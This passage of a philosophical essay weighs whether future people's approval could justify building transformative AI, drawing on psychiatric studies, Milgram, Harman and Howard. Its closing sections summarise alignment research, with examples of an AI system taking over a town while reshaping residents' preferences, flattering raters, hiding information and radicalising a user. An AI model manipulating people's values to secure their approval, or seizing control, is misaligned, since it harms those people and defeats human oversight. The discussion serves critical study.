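The gap widens if we count every eligible patient. The hospitals had 4,651, and half of them never had a first interview because they refused, were too unwell, or had already left. The 943 known approvers are 20% of all eligible patients. If every patient without an answer had approved, the figure would be 88%.

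Neither extreme is likely. Priebe and colleagues found that the people they followed up resembled the original sample in age, diagnosis and the other characteristics they measured, but they didn't measure resentment. Ward staff introduced patients to the researchers, so someone furious with the hospital might well have turned down an interview. In the earlier American study, Beck and Golowka acknowledged that they had been more likely to re-interview patients with good outcomes, which would have inflated the approval they found.

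Some patients who do answer may not be candid. *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users' and carers' experiences of assessment* (Bartl, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 interview-based studies of people detained in hospital and their carers. It found that some patients changed how they talked to staff, or disclosed less about their symptoms, to avoid a longer stay. Patients sometimes accepted treatment to avoid conflict or further coercion. This matters most for surveys done on the ward. Half of the European patients were still in hospital after one month, whereas Gardner and colleagues waited until people had gone home and promised them confidentiality.

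### Needing it and being grateful for it

Patients who agree that they needed to be in hospital are often still unhappy about how they were admitted. In the American study, patients' feelings about their admission did not improve, even though many had changed their minds about needing it. Gardner and colleagues therefore thought the name "thank you" theory was somewhat misleading. They compared the patients to people who come out stronger from an ordeal but aren't grateful to the unjust or insensitive person who forced it on them.

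South African patients gave similarly mixed answers. Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu (2023), in *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, interviewed 131 involuntary patients at discharge. Sixty-two per cent called their stay necessary and 58% said they were relieved, but only 37% were pleased about the admission. Whether most patients approved therefore depends on which answer we count as approval. The patients had no earlier interview, so the study can't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

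How staff use force also affects what people say later. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* uses data from ten European countries and probably includes many of Priebe's patients. After three months, 58% of those whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the rest. In *Relationship between perceived coercion and perceived justification of coercive measures*, Wullschleger, Vandamme and colleagues (2023) asked 97 patients in the Berlin region why they thought staff had restrained, isolated or forcibly medicated them. Patients who attributed this to their own condition, such as acute distress or being a danger to others, did not report a less coercive experience, but those who blamed incompetent, arbitrary or overstretched staff reported a more coercive one. The two questionnaires overlapped somewhat,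 which may have exaggerated the result about blaming staff, but not the one about patients' own condition.

Patients can also accept that something had to be done without accepting what doctors did. The patients with mixed views whom Katsakou and colleagues interviewed believed that they had needed acute treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but they also thought that a shorter voluntary stay, or less coercive help at home, might have been enough. By the standard of the footbridge example, they welcomed the help but did not endorse the decision. Future people might likewise be pleased to have transformative AI and still think it could have been built more slowly or safely.

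*Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* cites several papers in which young people recovering from anorexia said they appreciated the compulsory treatment they had fought against. This was more common among those who had a good relationship with their carers and clinical team, and who understood that the treatment was meant to keep them alive. The review adds that later gratitude does not usually justify paternalism in medicine, though some ethicists treat anorexia as an exception. The case is more like the bridge rescue than a gamble, and the danger came from an illness that affects judgement.

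The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, argued that if a reasonable number of patients later approve, doctors may have been right not to give the patients' refusals too much weight. He did not think that later approval cancelled the refusals. On this view, approval is evidence about how sound the earlier refusal was. This makes sense when someone refused during a psychotic episode, but it is much harder to apply to AI researchers who refuse the risk based on their own expertise.

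### Dax Cowart

Psychiatric patients may not have been able to judge their own interests, but that doubt is weaker for Dax Cowart, who argued his case for decades as a lawyer. In 1973 he started his car and set off a gas explosion that killed his father, burned most of his own body and left him blind. For 15 months, in three hospitals, he begged doctors to let him die rather than continue the agonising treatment, but they went on treating him.

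Cowart later married, practised law and said he had "a better quality life than most other people", according to Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent*. He still wished the doctors had let him die, and he believed they had no right to keep him alive against his wishes. According to Gunasekar (2018), the experience led him to campaign for patients whose doctors disregard their wish to die.

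Cowart clearly valued the life he had after his treatment, but he was not glad that the doctors had treated him. He would rather have died than go through those 15 months, even knowing what came after. Someone in 1973 could have correctly predicted that he would one day be happy, and wrongly inferred that he would approve of the treatment. Forecasts that future people will be glad we took risks with AI usually rest on the same inference.

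Cowart's claim about the doctors' rights goes further, since even a burn patient who was thankful for the treatment could agree with it.

The law professor Robert Burt disagreed with Cowart in a published conversation, *Confronting Death* (Cowart and Burt 1998). He thought that when a patient refuses treatment, the doctor must do more than ask what the patient wants before acting on the refusal. This may be a good argument for talking to a patient in terrible pain before letting him die. But it concerns what doctors owe a patient at the time of the refusal, and it would be just as strong if Cowart had stayed miserable for the rest of his life.

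Cowart is one man, so his case can't show how common his view is, and other burn survivors may well thank their doctors. But a defender of the argument from future approval can't treat him as confused or as judging too early, because he knew the outcome better than anyone.

### Milgram's participants

The psychologist Stanley Milgram openly cited his subjects' later approval as a moral defence of his experiments. At Yale University in 1961 and 1962, he told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter instructed them to give another man electric shocks of increasing strength whenever the man made a mistake. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the best-known version, 26 out of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling and protesting.

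Diana Baumrind, another psychologist, criticized the experiments in 1964. She argued that people come to a laboratory trusting the researcher, and that Milgram had used that trust to trap them into acts they themselves thought unworthy. She thought this could damage their self-image and their ability to trust authority later. She was not convinced by Milgram's claim that a friendly talk after each session relieved the tension.

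Milgram replied with the results of a questionnaire he had sent to participants, along with a report on the research, after the experiments were over. Of the 92% who returned it, about 84% said they were glad or very glad to have taken part, 15% were neutral, and just over 1% were sorry or very sorry. Four-fifths thought researchers should do more experiments of this kind. A psychiatrist also interviewed 40 participants who seemed most likely to have suffered, and found no signs of lasting harm.

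These numbers are much better than those from the psychiatric studies, and missing answers can't account for them. Even if none of the 8% who didn't answer were glad, the share would still be 77%. In 1977 Milgram concluded from reactions like these that the central justification for his procedure was that participants found it acceptable. That is premise 2 of the argument from future approval, applied to psychology. He also suggested that researchers could describe a planned deception to other people and go ahead only if most of them would have been willing to take part.

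The survey counts against Baumrind's prediction of widespread harm, though a short questionnaire might miss damage that people don't notice or don't like to admit. It does less to answer her complaint about the trap, since participants could be glad they took part even if Milgram had no right to deceive them. The questionnaire also couldn't have authorised the experiments, because Milgram sent it after the last one. Until then he had only his impressions of how people felt as they left.

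The participants' answers also depended on what Milgram told them. For *"Happy to have been of service"* (2015), the psychologist Alexander Haslam and colleagues read comments in Yale's archive that participants had returned to Milgram. Earlier writers had argued about whether the participants were distressed, but Haslam and colleagues thought that the participants' happiness needed explaining more. They traced it to the belief that they had contributed to a worthwhile scientific project, which Milgram and his staff encouraged during the sessions and afterwards. Haslam and colleagues therefore thought the main ethical problem was less the stress than the ideas Milgram used to relieve it, because those ideas made hurting someone for the sake of science seem admirable.

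We can't know from the archive what participants would have said if they had read a neutral report, or one by Baumrind, because nobody sent them one. But there is another reason to think the report mattered. The writer Gina Perry, who worked in the same archive and interviewed surviving participants, found that many had left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake. Some first found out from the report, months later, so they may have been glad partly because they had just learned that they hadn't hurt anyone.

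Milgram designed the experiment and wrote the report explaining what it meant, then asked participants who had just read that report whether they were glad to have taken part. His question began with the words "Now that I have read the report, and all things considered".

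## Why later gladness does not show that the choice was right

Milgram's participants may have been glad partly because of what he had told them. But even when people are well informed and nobody has steered them, being glad of a choice doesn't show that it was right. Elizabeth Harman explains why in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009).

One evening Harman has to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. People often reason like this, about jobs and marriages as well as evenings, and it seems sensible. Now imagine a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She knows it will be hard and may cost her a good education. She also knows that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, because then this child would not exist. She concludes that she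 should conceive now. Her argument has the same form as the one about the paper:

1. If I do this, I'll be glad I did it.
2. Therefore, I should do it.

Harman takes it as uncontroversial that the girl should wait. So something must be wrong with the girl's argument, but if the argument about the paper is fine, it's hard to say what the mistake is.

The girl's later gladness would be reasonable, so the mistake lies elsewhere. Harman sets aside cases of unreasonable gladness, such as when a drug makes you delighted with choices that are ruining you, or misleading evidence convinces you that a pointless expedition made a great discovery. The young mother, by contrast, fully understands her situation. She may even accept that things would have gone much better overall if she had waited, and still prefer the world with her child in it.

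### Reflection for Desires

Harman looks for a principle that would make the girl's inference work, and proposes one that she calls Reflection for Desires. It applies when you reasonably believe two things about the future: that you will reasonably prefer something to be true, and that you won't then be worse placed to know the facts or judge what is valuable. If so, you should prefer it now. With this principle, the girl can fill in her argument:

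1. I have decided to conceive, and I can predict that I will later prefer to have done so, reasonably and without being misled.
2. By Reflection for Desires, I should therefore prefer it now.
3. Therefore, I should conceive.

The principle looks plausible because a similar principle about beliefs looks plausible. Suppose you knew that tomorrow, after seeing the X-ray, you would reasonably be 90% confident that your leg is broken. It would be odd to be only 50% confident today, since your future self is in effect an expert on your leg. Harman allows that this may be right for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and whether your leg is broken doesn't depend on when you ask.

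Preferences are different, because what it is reasonable to prefer can change as you come to love different people, even if you learn nothing new. At twenty, the mother's love for her son gives her a reason to be glad she conceived. She doesn't have that reason at fourteen, when there is no son to love. Her preference is reasonable afterwards but unreasonable beforehand, so Reflection for Desires is false.

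The argument about the paper doesn't depend on the principle. Harman makes this point again in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), with a student who stays in to study for an exam instead of seeing a film. In the morning the student is glad, because passing matters more than a film, as it did the night before. Since the same considerations explain the gladness and make studying the right choice, the predicted gladness is good evidence for studying. But it is only evidence, and the student's reason to study is that the exam matters.

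Harman concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually a good reason to think you should do something, but that other facts can defeat it. Her list, which she says is partial, has four. The reasoning is bad if it should be clear to you that your gladness would:

- be unreasonable;
- result from misleading evidence;
- arise from love for someone or attachment to them;
- arise because you couldn't identify with the person you would otherwise have become.

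The last of these covers her example of joining the army reserves in peacetime. A lazy person who likes challenging authority can predict that the army will make them tough and respectful, and that they will then approve of the change. Harman doesn't think this is a good argument for joining, although she admits it may look like one.

Attachment and changed identity are likely to affect the gladness predicted in premise 1 of the argument from future approval. People living after transformative AI will love others they met in that world. If the technology has lengthened their lives or altered their minds, they may also find it hard to identify with the people they would have been without it. Some of their gladness might still have better grounds, such as a cure for a disease, but a forecast that they will be glad doesn't by itself distinguish that gladness from the rest.

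### Glad either way

We can see the problem more simply by applying the same reasoning to the other option. Suppose the girl waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties. She will love Tommy and be glad she waited, because otherwise she would never have had him. At fourteen she can predict that she would be glad of either choice, so by this reasoning she should both conceive now and wait, which is impossible.

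She might try to break the tie by choosing whichever option she would be gladder of. Harman answers with the example of Mary, who has four children and is only just making ends meet. A fifth would leave Mary and all four children considerably worse off. If she has the baby anyway, she will find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased that she was sensible. Love produces stronger feelings than prudence, so by this rule Mary should have the fifth child.

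Harman also rejects the weaker conclusion that both options are reasonable because the girl would be glad either way. An ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that her life will go much better if she waits. The fact that she would love a child she had now doesn't make it reasonable to have one. This weaker conclusion is closer to the argument from future approval, which claims only that developers may build AI, not that they must.

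We can run the same test on AI by comparing two possible histories. In one, developers build transformative AI in 2030, and in the other, governments hold it back until 2070. It goes well in both. In 2100, people in each history have children, friends and work that they would probably not have had in the other. People in the early history are glad that nobody waited. Most people in the late history are glad of the delay, or at least wouldn't give up their own children for a world in which the cures had come sooner. If predicted gladness justified building AI early, it would also justify waiting. A defender could reply that people in the early history would be more enthusiastic, but the same reasoning led Mary to have a fifth child.

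The two histories aren't perfectly symmetrical. A woman who is forty today and dies in 2055 of a disease that AI would have cured could reasonably regret the delay, however much she valued the life she had. This is a serious reason for speed, but like other arguments about people alive now, it rests on interests they already have rather than on later approval. The comparison also favours the developers by assuming that building early goes well.

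### Deciding for other people

The girl and the student mostly decide for themselves, whereas AI developers decide for others. Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks when "you'll be glad I did it" can justify deciding for someone else. Her question is narrower than Harman's. If you throw John a surprise party for his fortieth birthday, his gladness might show that you treated him permissibly, but not that the party was permissible overall, because his husband Paul may have been planning to cook him a special dinner.

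Howard starts with a principle she calls Predictive Glad: if I can predict that you will be glad I did something, then it is morally permissible for me to treat you that way now. This is clearly false as it stands, since your gladness might be irrational or ill informed. She therefore adds that your gladness must be reasonable and that you must know enough about your situation.

Howard then asks which later attitude should count. Dworkin spoke of consent, but she thinks there is reason to doubt that consent can come after the act, so she uses endorsement. Her principle of Future Endorsement holds that I may make a decision for you that you don't or can't endorse now, if I can predict that you will reasonably endorse it later. Endorsement requires more than gladness. A child whose parent quadrupled her college fund on slot machines can be glad to have the money without endorsing the bet.

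Howard finds much to like in Future Endorsement but rejects it as a sufficient justification. Parents' decisions help form the values their children later use to judge those decisions, as in her example of a clown who is grateful that his father broke his legs to give him a comical walk. Her solution is to consider what people would think if we didn't act as well as what they would think if we did. In her revised principle, I may do something on your behalf if you will reasonably be glad that I did it, and would reasonably have regretted my not doing it.

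| Choice | Attitude if it happens | Attitude if it doesn't | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Glad | Regret | Working |
| Sending Milo to school | Regret | Regret | Neither option |
| Giving Stevie cochlear implants | Glad | Glad | Neither option |

Milo is the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Stevie is a deaf baby in an example Howard takes from Harman. His hearing mother is deciding whether he should get cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve and work best when fitted early. Deaf adults she knows are glad to be deaf, so she can predict that Stevie would be glad if she refused the implants, but she can also predict that he would be glad if she accepted them.

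Howard argues that a tie like Stevie's means only that his mother has to decide on other grounds, and that she could still choose wrongly. Some advocates in the Deaf community accept that he could reasonably be glad of the implants but still believe that she would be mistaken to choose them.

By Howard's test, someone who wants to justify building AI now must show both that people would be glad if there were no delay and that they would reasonably regret one. Altman's lamplighter and Bostrom's letter from Utopia describe people in the successful future. Bostrom's narrator, writing from Utopia, does say that delay would be a cause for guilt. But the test requires us to consider people born in a world that had waited, and they might think about the delay quite differently.

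### Where Harman and Howard disagree

Harman thinks that parents should choose to cure a deaf baby. She argues that deafness limits a life in important ways, and that the experiences only deaf people can have, including those of Deaf culture, do not outweigh what they lose. In her 2015 paper, she imagines a safe and complete cure to set aside worries about surgery and the limits of implants. She thinks deaf adults can be entirely reasonable in being glad that nobody cured them, but are mistaken to infer from this that growing up hearing would have been no better for them.

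Howard doesn't think we have enough reason to believe that Stevie's life would go better with implants. Deafness may close off some possibilities or make them harder to reach, but that doesn't show that the ones it leaves open, or opens up, are worse. She says Harman's comparison, which many Deaf people would dispute, needs much more support. She adds that when deafness does narrow someone's options, it is often because of how society treats deaf people. Harman accepts that prejudice and neglect account for some of the burdens, but thinks no accommodation could remove others.

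Their criticisms of reasoning from gladness don't depend on who is right about this. To refute Reflection for Desires, Harman needs only the claim that parents aren't required to prefer leaving their baby deaf, and the case of the fourteen-year-old gives her a separate counterexample. Howard thinks Stevie's mother might be right to refuse the implants, but would still be reasoning badly if she relied only on the fact that he would be glad of it.

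They also disagree about how much gladness counts by itself. Harman thinks it is a good reason until something defeats it, while Howard thinks it is no reason until we have looked at the alternatives. Howard imagines choosing between working on the paper and catching up with an old friend. You would be glad of either, though neither would change whom you love or who you are. She argues that Harman's original example seems convincing because we tacitly assume we would regret going to the film. I'll-be-glad reasoning does seem persuasive mostly because of that assumption.

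Howard is more willing, though, to let attachments count. If we had to ignore every preference that grew out of a changed identity, parents could hardly ever justify piano lessons by saying that their children would come to love music. She thinks such preferences can count as long as we compare them across the options. Harman had already questioned that kind of comparison. If people can be reasonably attached to the results of a bad choice, perhaps they can also be reasonably averse to the results of a good one. Someone could then be glad of the wrong choice and regret the right one. Harman couldn't find a clear example and left open whether there are any.

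### Owing your existence to the choice

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace has studied why people in the young mother's position can't regret what they did. In *Replies*, a response to critics of his 2013 book *The View from Here*, he argues that loving someone commits you to affirming that they exist. This commitment extends back to whatever was necessary for their existence, a tendency he calls the affirmation dynamic. The mother can wish she could have had this same child later. But she knows that if she had waited, she would have had a different child, so she can't wish on balance that she had waited.

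Being glad about an outcome does not always mean being glad about the events that led to it. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace gives the example of firefighters who save people from a blaze. We can be glad of the rescue and still wish there had been no fire.

Wallace argues, against Bernard Williams, that being unable to regret a decision doesn't justify it. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family in Paris for the South Seas without knowing whether his art will succeed. On Wallace's reading, Williams thinks that if the painter succeeds, he will be unable to regret leaving, and that this justifies his decision after the fact. Wallace accepts only the first claim. The argument from future approval resembles the one he attributes to Williams, though taking risks with AI could endanger everyone's life, which the painter's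 decision did not.

If love commits us to affirming whatever it took to produce the people we love, that commitment has no obvious stopping point. A distant ancestor of your husband may have met her own husband in a refugee camp after a catastrophic and pointless war. Wallace concludes that your love may commit you to affirming the war, and he admits that this result is outrageous. Thomas Nagel, in his 2014 review of Wallace's book in the London Review of Books, proposed a "statute of limitations" that would let us treat much of the past as given. Wallace replies that any such cut-off would be arbitrary.

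Neither view helps the argument from future approval. If Wallace is right, later people may be committed to affirming nearly everything in their past, including atrocities, and their affirmation can't show that any of it was justified. If Nagel is right, people far enough in the future can take it as given that AI was built, without affirming or regretting it.

This matters for AI because what happens now will probably determine who exists later. David Velleman begins *Persons in Prospect* (2015) with what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Different policies lead different couples to conceive at different times, so different people are born. A technology that changed where people live and work would change who meets whom, and after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives were reasonably good, these people would have a reason to be glad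 of the choice that led to them, whatever it was.

Parfit suggested that a child who is glad to exist would probably waive any complaint about the circumstances of his birth. Velleman disagrees. The son of the fourteen-year-old can tell his mother that he is glad he was born and that she was wrong to have a child at that age. Before he existed, she could have known his reason for blaming her, because it was a reason against having any child so young. But she couldn't have acted on his reason for being glad, which comes from an attachment to his own life that he could form only once he was alive.

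Wallace gives the child's complaint less weight. In a passage that Nagel quotes in the London Review of Books, Wallace says that because a daughter is attached to her life, the complaint no longer gives her a basis for wishing that her mother had decided differently. But this only concerns what the daughter can regret, and it doesn't imply that her mother treated her well. Similarly, if someone born in 2090 can't wish that AI developers had waited, that doesn't imply that the developers treated that person well.

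Love may not be the right explanation of these changes in attitude. In *The Ethics of Existence*, Kieran Setiya (2014) imagines that any child you conceive in the next two months will have a serious and incurable disability. The child would have a good life, but with hardships they would rather not have faced, and you could wait. In his abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that we should often affirm inadvisable decisions like conceiving now in retrospect because of the moral impact of the child's existence, not because anyone has come to love the child. If so, a stranger's attitude could change in the same way as the parents'. But the decision was still inadvisable when you made it, so affirming it later would be a change of attitude.

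Setiya (2016) also argues in *Retrospection* that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the knowledge that such reasons exist. This may explain why forecasts of gladness carry so little weight. A mother can respond to her son's particular jokes and kindnesses, while a girl who has not yet had a child can respond only to the knowledge that the child would have some good qualities. A developer in 2026 knows just as little about everyone who will be born after AI.

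### Does approval add anything?

Suppose people in 2100 approve of the decision to build AI because it led to a cure for cancer. That is a good reason, but we already have it. We can weigh the chance of a cure against the chance of a catastrophe without asking what anyone in 2100 will think. Now suppose they approve because they love the people and the way of life that AI brought into being. That is a good reason for them, but nobody in 2026 has it. The argument from future approval therefore faces a dilemma. If later approval tracks reasons that are available now, any justification comes from those reasons rather than from the approval. If it doesn't, it is unclear what the approval adds.

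One reply is that later approval can be evidence of reasons that exist now but that we can't yet identify. Harman imagines a box that many people have opened. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, they are all glad they opened it, and their lives seem more fulfilling. You could reasonably open the box without knowing what was inside. She recommends asking such people why they are glad, to find out whether they have weighed what they gained against what they lost or are just attached to how things turned out.

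This works because other people have already opened the box and you can question them. Nobody has lived through transformative AI, so we can only forecast what such people would say. We have to base that forecast on the hopes and fears about AI that we already have, so it can't reveal a reason that we didn't put into it.

A better reply is that approval matters most where people disagree about what is good for someone. Howard points out that there may be no agreed answer to whether a particular child should go to school or learn at home. If the parents ask what their child will come to endorse, they have to consider the child's values instead of imposing their own. You may be morally required to go by what someone cares about even if you think they ought to care about different things. Going by their approval is then a way of respecting them, as well as a guide to benefits that everyone could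 have recognised anyway. Occasionally gladness is itself the reason to act. Howard thinks that if you would be glad to have sung at karaoke and would regret not having done it, that is reason enough to sing.

On this reply, later approval does matter, especially for parents whose children's lives will be very unlike their own. Stevie's mother can learn what he might come to value from deaf adults and adults with implants, without pretending to know what his life will be like. But Howard never treats approval alone as enough to justify such a decision, and she thinks a child's predicted attitudes usually indicate some other underlying reason.

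The reply is harder to apply to people born after transformative AI. If their values depend on whether and when developers build it, the developers can't decide which future to choose by respecting those values. The reply applies much better to people alive today, who already have values and disagree about whether the possible benefits are worth the risk. We can ask them what they think instead of forecasting it.

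## Approval that the decision itself brings about

People born after transformative AI will get many of their values from the world it creates, perhaps including their opinion of those who built it. If building AI causes people to approve of building it, it isn't obvious that their approval should count in its favour.

### The psychiatrist and the clown

John Rawls illustrated the problem with a case that Howard examines in detail. A psychiatrist is deciding whether to give a patient a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make her abandon one philosophical belief and adopt another. The patient may later sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement was irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may give it.

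Howard explains that the psychiatrist's reasoning is circular. He justifies the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but the only explanation he can give for her gladness is that he will have treated her. That explains her gladness but doesn't justify the treatment. If it did, any treatment that reliably produced gratitude would be justified, however much damage it caused.

Howard still thinks Rawls dismissed the patient's approval too quickly, because it matters how the treatment produces it. If the treatment implants the approval directly, the approval does not help justify the treatment. But over the following years the patient might develop new values that she can defend with her own reasons, and approve of the treatment in light of those values. The treatment would still be one cause of her values, but all values have causes, such as our families, bodies and circumstances.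 Parents shape their children's values without asking them, and most people think education should do the same.

This reply works better for children than for the patient. A child has to get values from somewhere, whereas the psychiatrist replaced a belief the patient already had. AI could both help form the values of people born later and change values that people alive now already hold.

The clown whose father broke his legs is a harder case. Howard takes it from the journalist A. J. Liebling, who told it in 1962 as a supposedly true story. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns went on television in Paris to explain why there were so few good young clowns. He said that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child to give him a comical walk, and he complained that some people would now disapprove.

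Nobody implanted this man's approval. He had grown old in the circus and could presumably say a good deal about what makes clowning worthwhile, so he seems to meet the condition Howard sets for Rawls's patient. Yet Howard thinks the man's father was obviously wrong, and few readers will disagree.

### Adaptive preferences

Howard uses Jon Elster's idea of an adaptive preference to explain what is wrong with relying on the clown's approval. On Elster's account, a preference is adaptive if it forms because the person's options have shrunk, without the person being aware of the process. They come to prefer what they can still have to what is now out of reach, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't get are sour. Some philosophers add a moral condition. Anita Superson requires that the circumstances be oppressive, and Martha Nussbaum requires that what people end up preferring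 be worse than what they lost.

Howard leaves such conditions out because she wants an argument that the father would have to accept. He thinks clowning is the best profession, so he would reject any argument that starts by calling a clown's walk a misfortune. But he can't deny that breaking the boy's legs will close off most other lives, because that is why he is doing it. So he can't know whether his son's later gladness will come from a love of clowning or from making the best of having no alternative, and therefore he can't use that gladness to justify what he does.

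The old clown may really have loved his work and not been deceiving himself. Howard has shown only that the father can't rely on a forecast of that love. To conclude that he should leave the boy's legs alone, she also needs her comparison with the life the boy would otherwise have had.

The argument also depends on which options we count. Howard thinks that Stevie's mother, unlike the clown's father, can reasonably deny that refusing cochlear implants takes options away from her son. Harman would probably disagree. Elster's definition avoids the question of which life is better, but we still have to decide which losses of opportunity matter.

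### Brainwashing, schooling and a society run by AI

Chwang faces the same problem because he thinks later consent can justify an act. He imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes passers-by into consenting afterwards to whatever he has done to them. One possible answer is to treat their consent as a change of mind and give more weight to their earlier opinion. But that doesn't help with children raised in a cult, who never held any other opinion and never had the chance to refuse. Ordinary parents also restrict their children while teaching them the values by which they will later approve of the restrictions.

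Chwang therefore looks at how the consent comes about. Brainwashing bypasses the person's own reasoning, so the resulting consent doesn't count. If you pull a pedestrian off an unsafe bridge, he still uses his own judgement to decide whether he minds. The same distinction applies to prior consent. If the scientist brainwashes you today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow, your agreement is worthless, but nobody infers that prior consent is always worthless. Chwang doesn't say exactly which causes are legitimate, and admits that anyone who relies on consent will eventually have to work this out.

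We can test both ideas on ordinary schooling. Teachers give reasons, and school usually opens up more careers than it closes, so a pupil's later approval should count. But very young children are a problem for Chwang, because a two-year-old learns to share her toys long before she can follow an argument for sharing. His condition is plausible in her case only if it requires that she can later question what she learned and give it up.

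An apprenticeship is a less clear case by Howard's standard. Liebling told the clown story while lamenting that French laws on child labour and compulsory schooling had stopped restaurants from training cooks from a young age. A boy who spends his childhood in a kitchen learns a craft and loses the chance to do many other things. By Howard's standard, his gladness at forty is a somewhat suspect justification for sending him there, but much less suspect than the clown's, which seems about right.

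Approval produced by indoctrination can meet both conditions. A cult might teach its children to argue well but give them only its own books. They reason carefully from what they have read and are free to leave, but none of them wants to. Nobody has bypassed their reasoning in any obvious way or taken away their options. Their approval is unreliable because the cult chose all their evidence. Carter's rule against withholding relevant information covers this case better than Chwang's condition or Howard's.

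Suppose that in 2100 AI systems teach most children, select most of the news and run most of the economy. People might think hard about history and conclude that their ancestors were right to build AI. Chwang would have no reason to reject their consent unless the AI systems had interfered with their reasoning, and it is unclear whether selecting their news would count as interference. If these people lived much longer and had far more choices than anyone today, their gladness about a cure for cancer would be quite reliable by Howard's standard. But if they could no longer run society without AI, their gladness about depending on it would be more like the clown's gladness about his legs. A forecast that they will "approve" would not show which kind of gladness they felt. And if the AI systems also wrote the history of how people came to build them, those systems would be in the same position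 as Milgram, who sent participants his own report before asking if they were glad.

### AI that changes the preferences people judge it by

A version of this problem arises in the design of AI systems. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that methods for aligning AI usually treat human preferences as fixed. In their example, Alice is worried about her health and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries works better than nagging her about her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

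Carroll and colleagues start from a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each step, an AI system takes an action, the world changes, and a reward function scores the result. In their version, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same event can score high under a person's later θ and low under their earlier one. Unless the same behaviour scores best under every θ the person could reach, the model doesn't determine what the system should do.

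An invented example with two periods shows how much can depend on the choice of θ. An AI system helps govern a town. In the first decade it either leaves the residents in charge or gradually takes over while getting them used to the change. In the second decade they live with the result. The residents care most about governing themselves at the start, but if the system takes over, they come to care most about comfort. The table gives the score for each decade and the total.

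| What the system does | Score by the initial preferences | Score by the changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the residents in charge | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Takes over | 2 + 1 = 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 |

If the designers tell the system to maximise the total by the residents' initial preferences, it leaves the residents in charge, because that history scores 10 and a takeover scores 3. If they tell it to use whatever preferences the residents have at the end, it takes over. Residents who stay in charge never change, so they still give their history a 10, but residents who have lived under the system give theirs a 16.

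Scoring each decade by the preferences people have at the time also leads to a takeover, by 2 + 9 = 11 to 10, because the residents' contentment in the second decade outweighs their dissatisfaction in the first. Carroll and colleagues show the same effect with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 by his original preferences, but each later one scores +100 by his new ones. With more than two steps, the system gets the highest total score by exposing him every time.

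Justifying a decision by later approval is like judging it by people's final preferences. Carroll and colleagues think this standard gives an AI system "carte blanche" to influence people, because their earlier preferences don't count. They compare it to a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn better ratings by being helpful, but also by flattering people or hiding information.

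A defender of later approval could reply that relying on initial preferences is no safer, and Carroll and colleagues would agree. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one even if he starts to have doubts. They also adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable. Judging the whole future by the values of 2026 could go wrong in the same ways.

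Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences count, and find problems with all of them. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the action at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out taking over the town, but in many situations it would allow only doing nothing.

They also note that retelling an example without changing its numbers can make the same influence look desirable. Suppose the town's system had taught the residents to read, and they disliked the lessons until they discovered books. The table could be identical, but most of us would now side with the final preferences. We can't judge from the scores alone whether a change in someone's values is legitimate. We also need to know how it happened, which is what Chwang and Howard were asking about.

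### Work since 2024

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses this question for people whose moral judgements vary over time. It argues that whether an AI system should follow a change depends on why the judgement changed. If someone answers differently because they have thought through all the information, the system should usually adopt the new answer.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI will influence people's preferences and propose limits on how it may do so. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, is that people looking back with their final preferences shouldn't much prefer another course that was readily available. Taken alone, this would permit the takeover of the town, because residents who had come to love comfort would score the alternative at only 4. But Kanwal and Tran combine it with other limits, including one on how far a system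 may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Their proposal is a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much shifting is too much.

So far the worry has been that AI will change people's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the possibility that it will stop them from changing. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values from past behaviour. Users adapt as social conditions change, but each assistant pulls its user back towards its somewhat outdated picture of them. For a single user whose surroundings change at a steady speed *v*, the distance by which the user's values lag behind is:

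lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

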